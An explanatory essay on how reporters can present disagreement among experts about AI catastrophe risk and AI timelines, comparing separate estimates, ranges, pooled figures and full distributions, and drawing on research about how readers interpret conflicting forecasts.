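The decision researchers Richard Larrick and Jack Soll have emphasised that averaging two experts' conflicting estimates can be more useful than relying on either expert alone. If the true probability is 55%, forecasts of 30% and 70% miss by 25 and 15 points, or 20 on average. Their midpoint misses by only 5, because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the true probability is 80%, both forecasts are too low, so their errors don't cancel and the midpoint misses by 30 points, the same as the forecasts' average error.

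The agreed range has the same midpoint, so the disagreeing pair have an advantage here only if their errors are more independent than those of the agreeing pair. Two forecasters who copied their range from the same report provide only one piece of evidence between them.

Whether it is reasonable to avoid disagreement depends mostly on what caused the disagreement. Suspicion makes sense when good data should lead competent people to the same answer, as with house fires. When the data are thin and reasonable methods differ, as with hurricanes, precise agreement may need more explaining than disagreement. The average of independent estimates from competent sources is usually a better guide than a range that sources copied from each other. If the decision can wait, it is often most useful to ask each source what they know that the others don't.

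## Reporting experts who disagree about AI risk and timelines

AI experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how soon it will outperform people at most kinds of work. Someone reporting their views can show the disagreement or combine the estimates into a tidier summary. Combining them is tempting if audiences distrust experts who contradict each other.

### How far the estimates diverge

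In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Days earlier, Chivers (2026) had reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It's hard to tell whether Christiano and the Anthropic researcher disagree, because losing control of AI needn't mean extinction, the near term is shorter than a decade, and a "meaningful" risk could be 2% or 40%.

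Surveys cover more people but give less detail about each. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was about 5%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% could both want to slow down.

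Forecasts of timing differ too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI working alone that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of that below 50%, but not far below. Probabilities of 55% and 45% would fit the two forecasts, even though they sound contradictory.

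The update from Lifland and colleagues, who write for a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, also gives "a 35-65% chance" that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The post's summary doesn't make clear whether its six authors all share this range or whether it spans their separate estimates. Separate estimates seem more likely, because the group publishes forecasts for individual authors and the post describes one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, as "the most bullish of us". If so, at least one author thinks the milestone will probably arrive before 2028 and at least one thinks it probably won't, and a news story that said the group "agrees on 35–65%" would hide that disagreement.

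### When the questions differ

Some apparent disagreements come from people answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which collects forecasts about AI. For one question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say that the state of AI best matched a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. The result, 23%, looked like the probability of that scenario. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be slower, and expected 23% of the others to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded its report after criticism.

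Timelines have the same problem. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind, including the first AI with a particular ability, its effects on the physical world and the point when human decisions no longer matter. One expert who says 2027 and another who says 2032 may be predicting different events.

Time frames can also change in the retelling. Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" correctly, but later describes it as "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

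### Five experts, four formats

Suppose five experts answer exactly the same question about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Their answers, invented for this example, are 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. A reporter could present them in four ways:

| Format | What readers see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | Named experts and their figures | Any experts the reporter leaves out |
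| Range | 1–80% | Where most answers lie, and whether anyone holds the whole range |
| Pooled estimate | 10%, 14% or 25% | How much the experts differ |
| Full distribution | All five answers | Who gave each answer, and why |

Reporting each expert's estimate separately works well if the reporter includes all of them. A reporter with room for only two may pick the 1% and the 80% because they make the liveliest story, and readers won't learn that the other three estimates fall in between.

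The pooled estimate depends on the method. The median, or middle answer, is 10%, and the mean is about 25%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95, 10/90, 30/70 and 80/20. Their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is about 0.159, which converts to a probability of about 14% (0.159 ÷ 1.159).

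Extreme answers also affect each method differently. If the most worried expert said 99% instead of 80%, the mean would rise to 29% and the odds-based figure to 23%. If the least worried said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would barely move, but the odds-based figure would fall to 6%. The median would stay at 10% in both cases. Two newspapers could therefore ask the same five people and print different figures, 10% using the median and 25% using the mean.

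A pooled figure also hides whether the experts disagreed, and a single headline date can do the same. The AI Futures Project set its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, around 2027, the year its lead author considered most likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author's median had already moved to 2028, and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

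Pooling improves accuracy when the experts' errors partly cancel, but AI forecasters have often erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

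Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, made the same kind of mistake. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders mostly overestimated it a little.

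Forecasters who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake. The evaluation organisation METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, and Mowshowitz says many other people reconsidered theirs because of it. If the report is mistaken, averaging those forecasts won't remove the error.

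### The trouble with a range

Summarizing five experts' estimates as "Experts put the chance at 1–80%" makes each expert sound extremely unsure. None of them said they were, and the one who answered 1% may consider 80% absurd. The range would be the same even if four of them had said 1% and only one had said 80%.

Asking more experts can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, so a survey of a thousand people might produce a range of 0–100%. The middle three answers here run from 5% to 30%, which is more informative if the reporter says that two of the five experts gave answers outside that range. Neither range is a margin of error, because the truth can lie outside every expert's estimate, as it did for many forecasts of AI progress.

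A range is appropriate when it describes one source's own uncertainty, because repeating it doesn't hide any disagreement. METR, for example, said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

Forecasts of when something will happen need more care, because each expert may give several dates with different probabilities. In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents gave three pairs for each milestone, each made up of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each response and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

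The combined curve is a pooled estimate, though it may look like a full distribution of expert opinion. If it shows a 50% chance by 2035, every expert may have said 50%, or half may have been certain the event would happen by then and half certain it wouldn't. Plotting the individual curves behind the combined one would show the difference.

### How readers interpret ranges

In 2013, Smithson asked 395 people to compare pairs of experts predicting either global temperatures or the value of the Australian dollar. 84% saw more conflict between one expert who said 2 and another who said 6 than between two who both gave the range 2–6. The topic made no significant difference.

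In two comparisons, 84% and 88% of participants also saw more conflict when one expert's range lay inside the other's than when the ranges were identical, even though the midpoints were the same. Two AI experts who said 5–15% and 1–19% would therefore probably seem to disagree. Merging their ranges into one can hide a disagreement that reporting each range separately could show.

Readers given a single range may settle on the middle of it. In a survey in 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports that described probabilities with words such as "likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant. Smithson reanalysed the answers in 2015 and found that 75% of the best estimates were within 5 percentage points of the midpoint between the lowest and highest.

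The five AI experts' answers range from 1% to 80%, and the midpoint, 40.5%, is about four times the median and higher than four of the five answers. But participants in the climate study chose their own ranges, and any best estimate inside a range 10 points wide or less was automatically within 5 points of the midpoint. People might treat a range as wide as 1–80% differently.

The midpoint isn't necessarily the best estimate. Smithson gives the example of a bookmaker who believes the probability is *P* but keeps a profit margin *w*, which produces a range from (1 − *w*)*P* to (1 − *w*)*P* + *w*. If that range is 1–80%, then *w* is 0.79 and *P* is only about 5%. The example shows that the best estimate depends on how the range was constructed, though five experts' answers aren't a bookmaker's odds.

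Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the climate panel's probability phrases as closer to 50% than it intended. Adding the numerical range to the sentence reduced the misunderstanding but didn't eliminate it. When an expert speaks of a "meaningful risk", a reporter can ask for a number and, if the expert won't give one, report that the expert declined.

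### When one scientist contradicts another

van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested what readers do with information about the person who disagrees. In three experiments with 105 to 110 people each, participants read 16 short, fictional news stories. A scientist made a claim, and a second person called the findings "debatable". This critic either specialised in the subject or worked in another field, and either had a vested interest or didn't.

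In all three experiments, readers trusted the original scientist less when the critic was a specialist, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Belief in the claim also fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. But every story included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much readers would have trusted the scientist if nobody had disagreed.

The critic's vested interests had much less influence. Students trusted the scientist about 0.3 points more when the critic had a vested interest, but the two groups of adults recruited online showed no detectable difference. In the third experiment, participants also rated the critic. They trusted critics with a vested interest about one point less, but did not trust the original scientist detectably more.

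Readers who learn that a forecaster works for an AI company may trust the forecaster less but still remember the forecast. Explaining how working there could affect the estimate would help. An employee might exaggerate AI's power to make the company's products sound impressive, or play down the danger to avoid regulation.

### Does this apply to AI?

Nobody seems to have tested conflict aversion with AI forecasts, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. There are good reasons to doubt that the preference would be strong. An AI catastrophe is a bad outcome, and the preference faded or even reversed among Smithson's students when outcomes were bad. Readers also rarely see a panel that disagrees about AI next to one that agrees on a range.

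The experiments mostly used two equally credible sources, but there are many AI forecasters, and they differ in expertise, employer and track record. Someone reading about AI risk also isn't usually choosing between gambles. They might support a regulation, change career or stop paying attention, and it's hard to predict which from a preference between two bets.

Timelines are even harder to classify. An early date may be good news to a patient hoping that AI will speed up a cure and bad news to someone whose job it could replace, and many people will see it as both.

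The loss of credibility is more likely to carry over, because it didn't seem to depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. So readers may trust AI experts less when the experts disagree, even if the readers' choices show no conflict aversion. A direct test could give one group the five separate estimates and tell another that all five experts agreed on 1–80%, then ask both groups how much they trust the experts and what they think the probability is.

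### Reporting the disagreement

A reporter can give one summary number and still show the spread. "The median was 10%, and the five answers ran from 1% to 80%" is short and makes the disagreement clear. With a large survey, a chart of all the answers would also show whether they cluster in one place or split into camps.

Readers also need to know why the experts differ. AI forecasters often use the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how much this trend will accelerate as AI systems grow more capable, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. Readers who know this can watch the trend to see which forecasts it supports.

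Explaining why experts disagree may also protect their credibility. Van Antwerpen and colleagues cite surveys in which people with less education were more likely to blame scientific disagreement on incompetence, while those with more education tended to blame complexity, randomness and bias. No one has tested whether explaining a disagreement about AI would change those judgments.

Experts' relevant expertise is worth mentioning because readers use it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, learning that disagreeing sources were doctors restored much of their credibility. Experts' interests and public positions are worth mentioning too. Lifland and colleagues, for example, call for an industry-wide pause in the same post as their forecasts. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but readers should know it, just as they should know when a forecaster's salary depends on AI development continuing.

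A reporter could write this about the five invented experts: "We asked five researchers for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. They said 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. They disagree mainly about whether companies would notice that a system was dangerous before releasing it. The researcher who said 1% works for an AI company, and the one who said 80% campaigns for a pause."
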